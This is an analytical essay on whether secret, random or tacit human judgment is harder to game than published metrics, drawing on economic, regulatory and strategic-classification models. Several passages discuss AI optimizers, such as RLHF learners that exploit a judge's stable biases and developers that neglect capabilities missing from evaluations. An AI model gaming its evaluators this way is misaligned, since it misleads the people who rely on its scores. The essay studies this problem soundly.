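# Whether opaque and unpredictable human judgment is harder to game than explicit metrics

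## What is meant by opaque, unpredictable and tacit judgment

Organizations that give out money, jobs or rankings have to score the work of the people who want them. Some use an explicit metric, a measure with a written rule that anyone can use to compute the score. Others rely on holistic judgment, in which a person reaches an overall verdict without a written formula. People may game either one, which means raising their score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. Those who distrust metrics often recommend human judgment instead, arguing that nobody can game a standard they cannot model. Others argue that a capable optimizer (any person, firm or training algorithm that searches for high scores) can learn what a judge rewards from the judge's verdicts, even if the judge could not explain them.

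Suppose a school district pays teachers a bonus for good annual reports on how their classes have progressed. In one version of the scheme, a clerk gives each report one point for every twenty words, up to a hundred points. In the other, a retired head teacher reads each report and marks it out of a hundred. The word count is very easy to game. A teacher who pads a report from 1,000 words to 2,000 doubles the score from 50 to 100, and knows this in advance. The retired head would probably give the padded report a lower mark, although nobody told her to look for padding.

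After the second scheme has run for some years in a staff room where everyone knows everyone else's marks, somebody notices that reports that open with a struggling pupil who improved get better marks than reports that open with class averages. The reader may not be aware of this preference. Teachers begin to open with such a pupil, and a few embellish the story. Marks go up, but the district learns no more about its classes. This is also gaming by the definition above. Teachers took longer to find this tactic than to find padding, and it probably gains them less, but they found it without seeing the reader's standards.

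The word-count example is exaggerated, though perhaps not by much. *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) includes a case study of essay-grading software that "rewards sophisticated garbage". Padding is only one kind of gaming. Other kinds described in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), an economic study of deliberately unclear pay schemes, include moving effort from valuable work that is hard to measure to work that is easy to measure, exploiting classification rules to make performance look better than it is, and shifting the timing of actions to catch a temporarily high reward.

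### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people or systems aim at it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote more narrowly that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by the name.

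The simplest variant, called regressional, occurs even when nobody tries to game the measure. If the measure is M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is random error, selecting for a high M also selects for a high e. Suppose, in the example of the teachers' reports again, that true quality and the reader's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 marks. A report that scores 20 marks above average will then, in expectation, be only 10 marks better than average. This happens with a human reader as well as a formula, and an erratic reader widens the gap. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a range where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the person who set the measure intervenes in a way that changes the measure but not the goal, as when a teacher trains pupils in test-taking technique.

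The dispute over human judgment is mostly about the adversarial variant, in which someone with their own goals knows or guesses what the regulator will select on and acts so that high scores serve those goals. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the variant closest to Campbell's law, which the psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s. His essay *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (reprinted as Campbell, 2011) states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the greater the danger that it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track.

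Campbell's own examples include human judgments that are open to corruption, so they do not quite support reading the law as a case for judgment over numbers. One example compares votes with census figures in Chicago. Officials took elaborate precautions with the vote and hardly any with the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for anything of the kind. A vote is a human verdict that requires no formula, but using votes to decide these things exposed the count to corruption. Campbell expected the same of opinion surveys once governments began to evaluate local services with them. He predicted campaigns to make respondents answer in a particular way, efforts comparable to stuffing a ballot box, and exaggerated complaints.

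Campbell valued qualitative knowledge. In the same essay he urged evaluators to collect the judgments of staff, clients and community observers, and to treat numerical results that contradicted them as suspect until someone understood the discrepancy. He thought either source could be wrong. But he was scathing about the discretion of officials. Administrators who refused to allocate scarce places by lottery, because that felt like playing God, were content to use what he called their "own incompetent and partisan judgment based on inadequate and irrelevant information".

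### Four properties that "opaque" runs together

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018), a conceptual guide to designing measures that resist gaming, lists secret metrics, randomization, choosing a metric after the fact, and "soft metrics" (Manheim's term for ratings that rest on human judgment) as separate devices, each with its own drawbacks. The guide reports no tests of these devices, but the separation is worth keeping because a judge's decisions can have any one of four properties (secrecy, tacitness, randomness and breadth) without the others.

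A rule is secret when those who apply it withhold it from the people they judge. If the school district hid its word-count rule, the scheme would be secret but would involve no human judgment. Google's search ranking is a real example. Ederer and colleagues recount that some retailers had manipulated their positions, and that when retailers asked for more openness about the algorithm, Google moved toward more opacity. *U.S. News* also moved partway toward opacity with its law school rankings. Its weights in 2013 were public, and law schools had already found ways to manipulate the inputs, for instance by cutting full-time places to raise their median admission scores. The largest weight, 40 percent, was for perceived quality, which is a matter of opinion. Schools seem to have tried to influence that as well, since they advertised their faculty's scholarship heavily to the magazine.

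Manheim thinks keeping a metric secret works when people cannot guess it and the data collection does not reveal it. The effect fades because every reward gives people some information about the rule behind it. Officials who know the rule may also leak it, particularly if their own superiors judge them by the same results. He therefore recommends secret metrics mainly for a single use, as with school tests that examiners write new each year, though even there some candidates have an advantage because they know the usual types of question. People also have to understand the goal without knowing the metric, or the rewards will seem arbitrary and will not motivate anyone.

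A tacit judge applies standards that the judge cannot fully state. One example is a doorman who admits the members of a club by their faces. He hides nothing, gives the same answer every night, and attends to one narrow question, but he could not write down how he recognizes anyone. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used face recognition as an example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". No one can steal or subpoena the doorman's rule, but someone may still be able to learn it. Polanyi held in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules of the craft that the master does not explicitly know, and critics of judgment make a similar claim about optimizers.

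Randomness means that the same work may get different verdicts, either by design or because the judge is inconsistent. Ederer and colleagues study a pure case in which an employer announces two pay formulas, each favoring a different one of two tasks, and commits to choosing between them at random with equal odds. The worker knows everything about the scheme except which formula will be chosen. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not be able to foresee which part of the field an examination would cover, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". Bevan and Hood drew on the same idea in 2004 when they proposed more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals.

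In Bentham's device, the syllabus is public and the exam questions are a sample from it. A candidate who has prepared one topic in ten will probably be asked about another, so the safe course is to learn all ten, which is what the examiner wanted. A reader who marks severely before lunch and kindly after it is also random, but her moods don't sample a syllabus, so they give teachers no reason to attend to neglected parts of the work. People who praise unpredictable judges tend to borrow Bentham's conclusion without checking that the judge's variation creates the same incentive. Manheim notes that even useful randomness has drawbacks, because random weights fit the true goal less well than chosen ones, people may think them unfair, and the uncertainty can reduce the motivation to do the work at all.

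Breadth is the judge's ability to respond to features that no metric listed in advance. For example, a court applying a legal standard such as "reasonable speed" is free to consider fog, a nearby school or a faulty brake. Its judgment is neither secret nor random by design, and it is not especially tacit, because judges publish their reasons. Ederer and colleagues mention the view that courts often prefer such standards to precise rules because vagueness leaves less to exploit, and they cite legal scholars who have made the same argument about taxation and contracts. Campbell describes a case in Texarkana that shows the value of an observer who can look beyond the score. Contractors who taught disadvantaged children were to be paid according to the gains in the children's test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. This counted as success on the agreed measure, but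 an outside evaluator uncovered what they were doing.

Designers who choose a metric after the work is done can discard any indicator that people have plainly inflated, which gives the metric some breadth. Manheim warns that this allows unfair discretion and corruption, and would limit the late choice to parts of the metric, such as the weights. He writes that soft metrics can avoid certain pitfalls. For instance, programmers who rate one another will not reward fast, sloppy code that their colleagues have to fix. But soft metrics have their own forms of gaming, including "currying favor" and trying to look more productive than one is. He adds that peer ratings can lead to backstabbing where one person's gain is another's loss.

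A human judge need not have any of the four properties. A boss who always promotes whoever leaves the office last is as predictable as a word count, and everyone in the office will stay late. The retired head teacher has tacit standards, considerable breadth and some inconsistency, but she is secretive only in that she returns marks without comments. We could therefore infer little about her from a finding that secret formulas deter gaming.

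### The two arguments

With the properties apart, the case for judgment comes to five premises.

1. To game a score, an optimizer has to know or discover which features of the work raise it.
2. A published metric supplies that knowledge at no cost.
3. A holistic judge does not supply it, because the judge's standards are secret, tacit or variable.
4. If somebody tries a trick anyway, the judge can notice it and mark it down, even where no rule foresaw it.
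5. People who cannot aim at the score will put their effort into good work.

So holistic judgment is harder to game than an explicit metric. The argument uses secrecy, tacitness and randomness in premise 3, and breadth in premise 4. Premise 5 is doubtful as stated, because people who cannot tell what counts may also do less or spend their time pleasing the judge.

The reply grants premises 1 and 2, and holds that the optimizer needs nothing except verdicts.

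6. An optimizer can see verdicts on many pieces of work, its own or other people's.
7. Those verdicts depend in part on a judge's bias, a stable tendency to reward features other than quality, such as length, confidence or agreement.
8. Anyone with enough verdicts can estimate a stable tendency, whether or not the judge can state it.
9. Some of the features in question are cheaper to supply than quality, and the judge does not catch them.

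So an optimizer with enough verdicts can game a holistic judge. This does not strictly contradict the first conclusion, because a judge might be much harder to game than a word count and still be quite gameable. Much depends on how many verdicts are needed. Suppose that opening a report with the struggling pupil adds 3 marks, and that marks otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10. Someone comparing reports that open this way with reports that don't would need about 90 of each before the difference was twice its standard error. A teacher who writes one report a year would never collect that many alone. Sixty teachers who pooled their marks could do it in three years if half of their reports opened each way, and a computer program that can obtain thousands of verdicts could do it easily.

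No single kind of evidence bears on all nine premises. Studies that compare people who know a rule with people who don't bear on premises 2 and 3, but they mainly test secrecy, because the rule is usually a written one. Economic models of hidden or random criteria bear on premise 5, because they predict where workers will put their effort when they can't tell what will count. Whether judges catch tricks (premises 4 and 9) depends on how hard it is to evaluate work compared with producing it. Studies of people who ingratiate themselves with interviewers and managers give some indication of how often judges fail and which biases they have (premise 7). The most demanding test of premises 6 and 8 comes from artificial intelligence, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a model toward the outputs that people will probably prefer. The optimizer in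 RLHF draws on far more verdicts than the staff of any workplace could collect.

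## Incentive models in which the criteria are hidden or random

Calculation can partly settle whether people who cannot aim at the score will put their effort into good work (premise 5). Ederer and colleagues did this for their scheme in which a coin toss picks between two pay formulas. In their model, the coin toss works only on workers who dislike risk, which limits how far the result applies to other optimizers, especially computer programs.

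### A worker who knows which task is easier

In one model, an employer hires a technician to repair machines and keep records of the repairs. She can measure his output on each task with some random error, but cannot observe his effort. Half of all technicians find repairs easier and half find records easier, and only the technician knows which kind he is. A unit of effort on his harder task burdens him λ times as much as a unit on his easier one, where λ is 1 or more. If E is his effort on the easier task and H his effort on the harder one, his total burden is half the square of (E + λH).

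The employer wants both tasks done because repairs or records alone are worth little to her. Her benefit is a weighted average of the worker's two efforts, with a weight of δ on the smaller and 1 on the larger. If δ is 3, the neglected task counts three times as much as the favored one. Dividing effort equally is efficient whenever δ is greater than λ.

She pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured output. If the two rates are equal and published, every technician does only his easier task. If she knew which task that was, she could pay λ times as much for the other one. He would then be indifferent about how to divide his effort, and Ederer and colleagues assume that an indifferent worker does what the employer prefers. (The assumption favors published contracts, so it works against their own conclusion.)

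But the employer doesn't know which task the technician is quick at, and letting him choose between two contracts does not help. Let λ be 1.25, and suppose the contract designed for technicians who are quick at repairs pays 1 per unit for repairs and 1.25 for records, while the other contract reverses these rates. A technician who is quick at repairs gains 0.5 from the contract designed for him, after subtracting the cost of his effort. He gains 0.78 if he takes the other contract and does only repairs, so he takes that one and neglects the records. The employer could add a larger fixed sum to the contract designed for him, but then technicians quick at records would choose it too, since it pays the higher rate for records. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. At best, the employer gets balanced effort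 from one kind and overpays the other.

The problem disappears when λ is exactly 1, but it does not shrink gradually as the tasks become more alike. If λ is even slightly above 1, an employer who values balance enough suffers a sudden drop in her payoff, because even a small preference for one task leads a worker to specialize completely.

### How the coin evens out effort

Under the random scheme one formula pays β per unit of repairs and kβ per unit of records, and the other swaps the two rates. The employer chooses k, which lies between −1 and 1, and commits to a fair coin. A technician who does only repairs now faces a gamble between good pay and poor pay. He can insure himself by working on the records too, since a technician with equal outputs earns the same whichever way the coin falls. If he works on both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

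E − H = ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures how strongly he dislikes variation in his pay. The gap narrows as r rises, and also as k falls, because a lower k makes the two formulas more different and the gamble worse.

In an example where λ is still 1.25, β is 1 and k is 0, the coin decides which output earns anything. With r at 4, the technician puts 0.23 units of effort into his easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. With r at 1, he puts in 0.32 and 0.10. Once r falls to about 0.5, he ignores the harder task, just as he would under a published formula.

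As long as the worker works on both tasks, his total effort, with the harder task weighted by how much harder it is, is 0.44 however much he dislikes risk. Under a published formula with the same average rates, he would exert 0.5, all on the easier task. So in this model, uncertainty about the criteria reduces effort only a little. Most of what it costs the employer is higher wages, because a worker who dislikes risk will turn the job down unless she pays him extra for the gamble.

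That drawback explains why opaque contracts are sometimes worse than published ones. Ederer and colleagues identify three conditions, any of which is enough to make some published contract better.

- The worker has no useful private information, either because the employer knows which task he finds easier or because he finds them equally easy. She can then get balanced effort without a coin.
- The worker does not dislike risk enough to work on both tasks. He specializes anyway, and the coin only adds to the wage bill.
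- The employer's wish for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference between the tasks (δ is no greater than λ), so specialization is efficient.

They also prove that the random scheme beats every published menu in three environments, provided that the employer values balance enough. In the first, the worker's private preference between the tasks is very slight. In the second, the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer measures output with little error. In the third, the measurement errors on the two tasks are tiny or move closely together, so the employer loses nothing by basing pay mostly on one measure. In all three, the employer does almost as well as if she knew the worker's type. These are limiting cases, but numerical calculations away from the limits gave the same pattern.

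The result depends heavily on the restriction to linear pay. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could use any formula, some published nonlinear contract would give the worker the same incentives as the coin and cost the employer less. They exclude such contracts because they would be hard to describe and understand. This is a fair objection to the exact optimum, but some nonlinear rules are simple, such as paying for whichever output is lower. They have shown that a hidden choice between simple formulas can beat a published simple formula, but not that opacity beats explicit metrics in general.

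### Ten hours, two tasks and a coin

The role of risk aversion is easier to see without measurement error or effort costs. An agent has 10 hours. Task A yields 1 unit an hour and task B yields 0.9. After the work is done, a fair coin flip determines which of the two outputs the employer pays for, at a price of 1 per unit.

A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about average pay, puts all 10 hours into A. This earns 10 half the time and nothing the other half, for an expected pay of 5. An even split earns either 5 or 4.5, which averages 4.75. Each hour moved from A to B lowers expected pay by 0.05, so the coin gives the agent no reason to work on B.

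If the agent has logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of pay is worth the same amount to them, the best division is 5 hours and 5 hours. This pays either 5 or 4.5, a gamble worth as much to the agent as a certain payment of about 4.74 (the square root of 5 × 4.5). Putting all the hours into A would risk earning nothing, which under logarithmic utility is infinitely bad. That is an extreme assumption. Under the exponential utility that Ederer and colleagues use, the hours in A fall gradually as the agent's dislike of risk (r) grows, from 10 when r is below about 0.01 to 7.5 when r is 0.02 and 5.3 when r is 0.1.

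| Agent | Hours in A | Hours in B | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Logarithmic utility | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |

In machine learning, a learner that maximizes expected reward is risk-neutral. If the weights on different features of its work are random, and the draw does not depend on what the learner does, its expected reward equals the reward it would get from the average weights, so random weights should affect it just as their average would. This is an inference from the model, not a result that Ederer and colleagues state. In the example, the coin is equivalent to a published rule that pays half a unit for every unit of either output, and the agent would exploit that rule by doing only A. The inference would fail for a learner whose designers had penalized variation in its reward, and the proper way to check it is through experiments on AI training with randomized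 criteria.

Randomness can still be useful against a risk-neutral optimizer, because the average of the possible criteria may itself be a good criterion. Suppose that both tasks have diminishing returns, so that output rises with the square root of the hours (and task B still yields only 0.9 as much). The risk-neutral agent now spends about 5.5 hours on A and 4.5 on B. The employer gets nearly balanced work while measuring only one output, chosen by a coin flip. Publishing the average as the criterion would produce the same division, but she would have to measure both outputs. Bentham's examination has the same advantage, since a few questions can stand in for a whole syllabus.

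Averaging can also leave an incentive too weak to change behavior. Ederer and colleagues cite 2006 work by the economist Edward Lazear on speeding and school tests, where the authority can check only some of what people do. Suppose there are ten roads and one police car, and speeding on any road is worth 20 dollars to a driver. If the fine is 300 dollars and the car's location is hidden, the expected fine on each road is 30 dollars, so nobody speeds. If the fine is 150 dollars, the expected fine is 15 dollars, and drivers speed on all ten roads. The police would then do better to announce where the car is, which would prevent speeding on that road.

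Unlike a coin, a human judge sees the work before deciding what to reward. Ederer and colleagues consider an employer who waits for the results and then picks whichever formula she likes. Because she pays the reward herself, she tends to pick the formula that puts more weight on the smaller output. Neglecting a task therefore makes it more likely to carry the greater weight. This discretion narrows the gap in effort between tasks more than a coin toss does and exposes the worker to less risk, so the employer does at least as well as with a coin toss.

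The ten-hour example suggests that paying for whichever output turns out lower would work on a risk-neutral agent too. An agent who expects this rule does best by spending about 4.74 hours on A and 5.26 on B, which makes the outputs equal. The pressure toward balance comes from the judge's response to the work, which the agent can predict. If the judge published the rule, it would be an explicit metric.

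### Secret stress tests

Secrecy can restrain even a risk-neutral optimizer if it hides where the judge is likely to be wrong. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether regulators should reveal the models they use to project how much capital a bank would have left in a crisis. They conclude that revealing the models invites gaming but secrecy can deter good investments, and that some disclosure may be best.

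In a working paper, Leitner and Williams (2020) model a bank that can hold either a safe asset, which always passes the regulator's test, or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only an estimate from a model, which tends to give better assets higher estimates. The bank would like to hold the risky asset whatever its value in a crisis, but society benefits only if that value is high enough. If the estimate falls below a pass mark, the regulator makes the bank swap the risky asset for the safe one, and the bank incurs a cost.

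If the regulator reveals the estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is a pass, including when it knows that the asset would do badly. Its own superior knowledge has no effect on its choice. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to work out its chance of passing, p, from what it knows about the asset. With a gain of u from passing and a cost of c from failing, it buys only if

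pu ≥ (1 − p)c, or equivalently p ≥ c / (u + c).

For example, if the bank gains 1 when an asset passes and loses 3 when it fails, it needs at least a 75 percent chance of passing. Better assets are more likely to pass, so the bank buys only those above a certain quality. This is true even if the bank doesn't mind risk, because the condition only compares expected gain with expected loss. Secrecy prevents the bank from knowing the regulator's errors, so the asset's true quality is its best guide to the verdict. The retired head teacher who marked annual reports was in a similar position to the regulator until somebody noticed her weakness for struggling pupils.

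However, the bank also gives up some investments that would have been good for society. In the example, it doesn't buy an asset with a 70 percent chance of passing, however useful that asset would be. Leitner and Williams cite evidence from 2016 that banks cut mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would define a qualified mortgage. This only indirectly supports an effect of secret tests, because the banks were uncertain about a rule that was still being prepared.

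A regulator who can choose the pass mark can keep the model secret and make the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that this is always better than revealing the estimate in full, provided the pass mark suits the individual bank. Secrecy stops the bank from exploiting errors in its favor, and the lower pass mark reduces its fear of errors against it. If the regulator has to apply one mark to banks that differ enough, full transparency can be better, because a mark that makes one bank suitably careful will deter another from good investments.

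Partial disclosure can do better still. Suppose the regulator makes an announcement only when the estimate is well above the pass mark. A bank that hears nothing infers that its asset is less likely to pass, and becomes more careful. The drawback is that a bank that hears an announcement knows it will pass, and will buy the asset even if it is a bad one. The regulator could instead restrain banks with a harder test, but that would mean rejecting more good assets. According to Leitner and Williams, some disclosure may be worthwhile if, for instance, banks have a high appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are not very costly.

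Leitner and Williams show that if the regulator cannot change the pass mark, and it is so high that secrecy makes banks too cautious to buy good assets, the regulator should identify some of the assets that would certainly fail. Banks can then be slightly more optimistic about the remaining assets, which gives them enough confidence to buy the good ones.

All this assumes that the regulator will stick to the announced policy. Under the best secret policy, the regulator sometimes fails a bank even though the asset is probably good for society, given the estimate and the bank's decision to buy. The threat of being failed in this way keeps banks careful. A human judge with full discretion would be tempted to relent each time, and banks that foresaw this would have less reason to be careful. The freedom to make exceptions, often considered an advantage of human judgment, therefore weakens the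 deterrent here.

### Evaluators whose tests miss what matters

Leitner and Williams's regulator at least has an estimate of what matters, but an evaluator of AI systems may have no test at all for some important capability. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that society cares about and a developer who may know others. The evaluator announces how it will score the system, the developer builds the system, and the evaluator then scores it.

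If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to improve on anything outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such scheme there are circumstances in which the developer's best response falls short of what society would want. They propose instead keeping the tests private and scoring the system on one drawn at random. In their model, the developer is risk-neutral, so it maximizes its expected score under its own beliefs about which tasks the evaluator might hold. As inferred from the ten-hour example, the developer does not hedge. It responds to the random draw as it would to an average weighted by those beliefs.

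Suppose society cares equally about arithmetic, translation and the refusal of dangerous requests, but the evaluator has tests only for arithmetic and translation. If the evaluator publishes its tests, the developer gives refusal no weight. If it keeps them private, the developer might guess that there is a 40 percent chance of being scored on arithmetic, 40 percent on translation and 20 percent on refusal. The developer then gives refusal a weight of 20 percent, although no test for it exists. This incentive depends on the developer's mistake, because a developer who correctly guessed that there was no test for refusal would still neglect it.

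Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society is at most 4B × TV. B is the largest difference that the choice of system can make to any task score. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each task's weight in society's priorities and its weight in the developer's beliefs. In the example, TV is about 0.13, so the loss is at most 0.53B. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, the loss is zero. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only when TV is below a quarter.

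A developer may do no work on a task even if the task has positive weight in its objective. With constant returns, as in the simple ten-hour example, a risk-neutral developer would put all its effort into the capability with the highest return. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, improving one skill took capacity from others, but the early gains in any skill required little capacity. A developer in that position spreads its effort for the same reason as the agent with diminishing returns.

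Truong and colleagues also let the game repeat, with the evaluator revealing the tasks it used in each round. The developer updates its beliefs, sees which tasks never come up and gradually neglects them. If it starts with beliefs that match society's priorities, the bound on the loss after t rounds with k tasks in each is

4B × kt / (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks and 10 per round, the guarantee has run out after 14 rounds, since the bound then exceeds B. Drawing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. Cutting the number from 16 to 1 roughly quadruples the standard deviation of the score, if the evaluator has many tasks to draw from.

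Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep finding out what its tests lack, through audits and reports of failures in use, and shift its tests accordingly. They simulated 200 rounds using 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions for language models. The evaluator's 90 tests covered four of eight underlying skills. Without correction, the loss grew round after round, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator redirected a tenth or a fifth of its testing toward the gaps each round, the loss rose at first and then declined. No real developer took part, and the simulated evaluator was most likely to discover the largest gaps, which they call the most demanding requirement of their scheme. With 400 tasks, scores that vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a correction rate of one tenth, their formula for the best number of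 tasks per round gives about two. Scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would then swing by about 0.2 through luck alone, which few people would accept in a ranking.

### Missing from the models: tacit standards, tricks and repeated verdicts

The judges in all three models use rules they could write down in full, rather than tacit standards, but they choose to withhold or randomize part of them. The employer pays by formula, the regulator compares an estimate with a pass mark, and the AI evaluator computes scores on tasks. The models are therefore relevant to secrecy and randomness, but much less to breadth. The employer who chooses her formula after seeing the results is a partial exception, though she too chooses between two formulas that she wrote in advance.

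These models also leave out most of what people ordinarily call tricks, such as padding a report or flattering the person who reads it. The technician can neglect his records but cannot fake them, and apart from random error, all his measured output is real work. The bank can choose an asset that the regulator's model rates too highly, but it cannot inflate the rating. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer actually improves on whatever the evaluator tests. If faking took less effort than working and raised the score under every formula the employer might choose, choosing among the formulas at random would not discourage it.

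The most serious omission is learning, since Ederer and colleagues and Leitner and Williams each analyze a single round. This may not matter much in the coin-toss scheme, because the worker already knows both formulas and the odds, and past tosses of a fair coin don't help predict the next one. But a human manager who varies what she rewards is unlikely to be so even-handed. If she favors repairs 70 percent of the time, a technician would need only about 25 past verdicts before the difference from a fair coin was twice its standard error. Knowing this, the agent with logarithmic utility would move from 5 hours on each task to 7 on the favored one and 3 on the other. A bank that took the same secret test every year could likewise learn which kinds of asset the regulator's model overrates, and an asset's true quality would then no longer be the bank's best guide to passing.

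## How an evaluator can be learned from its verdicts

Anyone who faces the same judge repeatedly can collect evidence about her, as a bank can by taking the same secret test every year. To work out how much evidence they need, we can write a verdict as a sum:

V = Q + bf + e.

Q is the quality of the work, and f is 1 if the work has a particular feature unrelated to quality and 0 if not. The judge's bias, b, is how much that feature adds to the verdict on average, and e is noise that averages zero. For the retired head teacher, f is 1 when a report opens with a struggling pupil, and b is 3 marks.

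Secrecy hides the bias b from the people the evaluator judges, tacitness hides it even from her, and a larger e makes it harder to tell apart from luck, but none of them changes b. A teacher who opens with a struggling pupil gets 3 extra marks on average even if nobody in the school knows about the bias. Only breadth can reduce it, because a judge who notices a trick can start to discount it.

To estimate b, a learner would ideally compare verdicts on pieces of work that are equally good and differ only in f. Someone who only looks at which reports do well may be misled, because the best teachers might open with a struggling pupil for unrelated reasons and earn their high marks from the rest of the report.

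People can even exploit a bias without estimating it. Imagine a large group of teachers, half of whom open their reports with a struggling pupil. Each year, teachers whose marks are in the lower half copy the opening of someone in the upper half. Suppose the struggling-pupil opening adds a tenth of a standard deviation to a mark, and everything else in the reports varies at random from year to year. The share of teachers using it then rises from 50 percent to 52 percent after one year, 75 percent after about 14 years and 90 percent after about 27. Reinforcement learning similarly makes outputs that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for their scores.

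### How many verdicts a learner needs

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a trick adds 0.1 to the average verdict. Someone submits n pieces of work with the trick and n equally good pieces without it. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). For a difference of 0.1 to stand out at the usual 95 percent level, it has to be 1.96 standard errors, so

n = 2 × (1.96 / 0.1)² ≈ 770.

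Even with 770 verdicts on each version, the learner would miss the trick about half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to fall below 0.1 as above it. Finding the trick four times out of five takes about 1,570 verdicts on each version. The number needed rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the trick's effect. The struggling pupil had an effect of 0.3 on this scale, so about 90 reports of each kind were enough.

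A job applicant who has five interviews and tries the trick in three of them could detect its effect only if it added about 1.8 standard deviations. If the applicant adopted whichever version went better, they would choose correctly about 54 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. A platform that collects a million ratings and splits them equally between two versions could detect an effect of 0.004 standard deviations. It could instead use the same ratings to test about 650 tricks with effects as large as the original's one after another, or many more at once by varying each feature independently.

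These figures are probably too reassuring about the cases in between. Scientists use the 95 percent level as a standard, but someone who only wants higher scores can act on weaker evidence. With 100 verdicts on each version, choosing the one that scored better is right about 76 percent of the time. A wrong choice matters little if the trick takes no effort to use.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study a related problem, strategic classification, in which people change their features to get a favorable decision. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books. In their model, an evaluator publishes a rule, and applicants change their features if acceptance is worth more to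 them than the expense and effort of changing them. The evaluator wants its decisions to be correct for the applicants' original features.

A published rule can produce correct decisions despite this kind of gaming. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Each point an applicant adds to their score cancels a third of the benefit of acceptance, so nobody adds three or more. With a published pass mark of 50, applicants with 48 and 49 inflate their scores and get in. With a pass mark of 52, applicants with 50 and 51 inflate theirs and get in, while those with 49 don't try. Every decision is then correct, although the qualified applicants with 50 and 51 lose part of the benefit by having to inflate their scores.

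To set such a rule, the evaluator needs to know what gaming costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that the evaluator can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the costs have a simple structure, as when each extra book has a fixed price. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule can be computationally intractable. Keeping the rule secret is an alternative, but they called secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes. They allowed that good performance might require secrecy in some cases.

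### The price of opacity

An evaluator might hope to get the benefits of both approaches by designing a rule that withstands gaming and then keeping it secret. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, examined this policy. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the evaluator's rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the share of people whom the evaluator classifies wrongly when they respond to their estimate, and the second is the share it classifies wrongly when they respond to the rule itself. A positive price means that secrecy makes the evaluator less accurate.

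In the example with scores from 1 to 100, suppose the evaluator keeps its pass mark of 52 secret and applicants believe that it is 51. An applicant with 50 moves up to 51, an applicant with 51 stays there, and both fail although they are qualified. If there is one applicant at each score, the price of opacity is 2 percentage points. It would be 50 points if half of all applicants had scores of 50 or 51. A small error in the estimate can therefore make many qualified applicants fail, because those who have to move stop exactly at what they think is the pass mark.

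Ghalme and colleagues proved that everyone whose result changes under secrecy goes from acceptance to rejection. Some of these people are unqualified, and rejecting them is the benefit of secrecy, but the rest are qualified. The "price of opacity" is the share of all people who are qualified and lose their acceptance, minus the share who are unqualified and lose theirs. It must be positive if the share of people whose results change is more than twice the published rule's error rate, because the unqualified people among them already count as errors under that rule.

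The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces the evaluator's errors. If the evaluator in the example had ignored gaming and set its pass mark at 50, publishing the mark would have let in the unqualified applicants with 48 and 49. If it had kept the mark secret and applicants had guessed 49, it would have rejected them both and still accepted everyone who was qualified. In this example, secrecy helps an evaluator that ignored gaming but harms one that raised its pass mark to allow for it. Ghalme and colleagues also constructed a population in which the price of opacity stayed well below zero however many examples applicants saw.

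They tested the idea in simulations in which each applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's features and verdicts. In one simulation, people differed on a single normally distributed feature, and those above the average were qualified. The price of opacity was about 50 points when applicants saw very few examples, and it leveled off at about 30 points once they saw roughly 100, even though their estimates were nearly exact. The design makes a high price likely, because acceptance is worth enough for people to raise their feature by up to two standard deviations. A robust pass mark is therefore about two standard deviations above the average, and the 48 percent of people between the average and that mark all have to raise their feature to be accepted.

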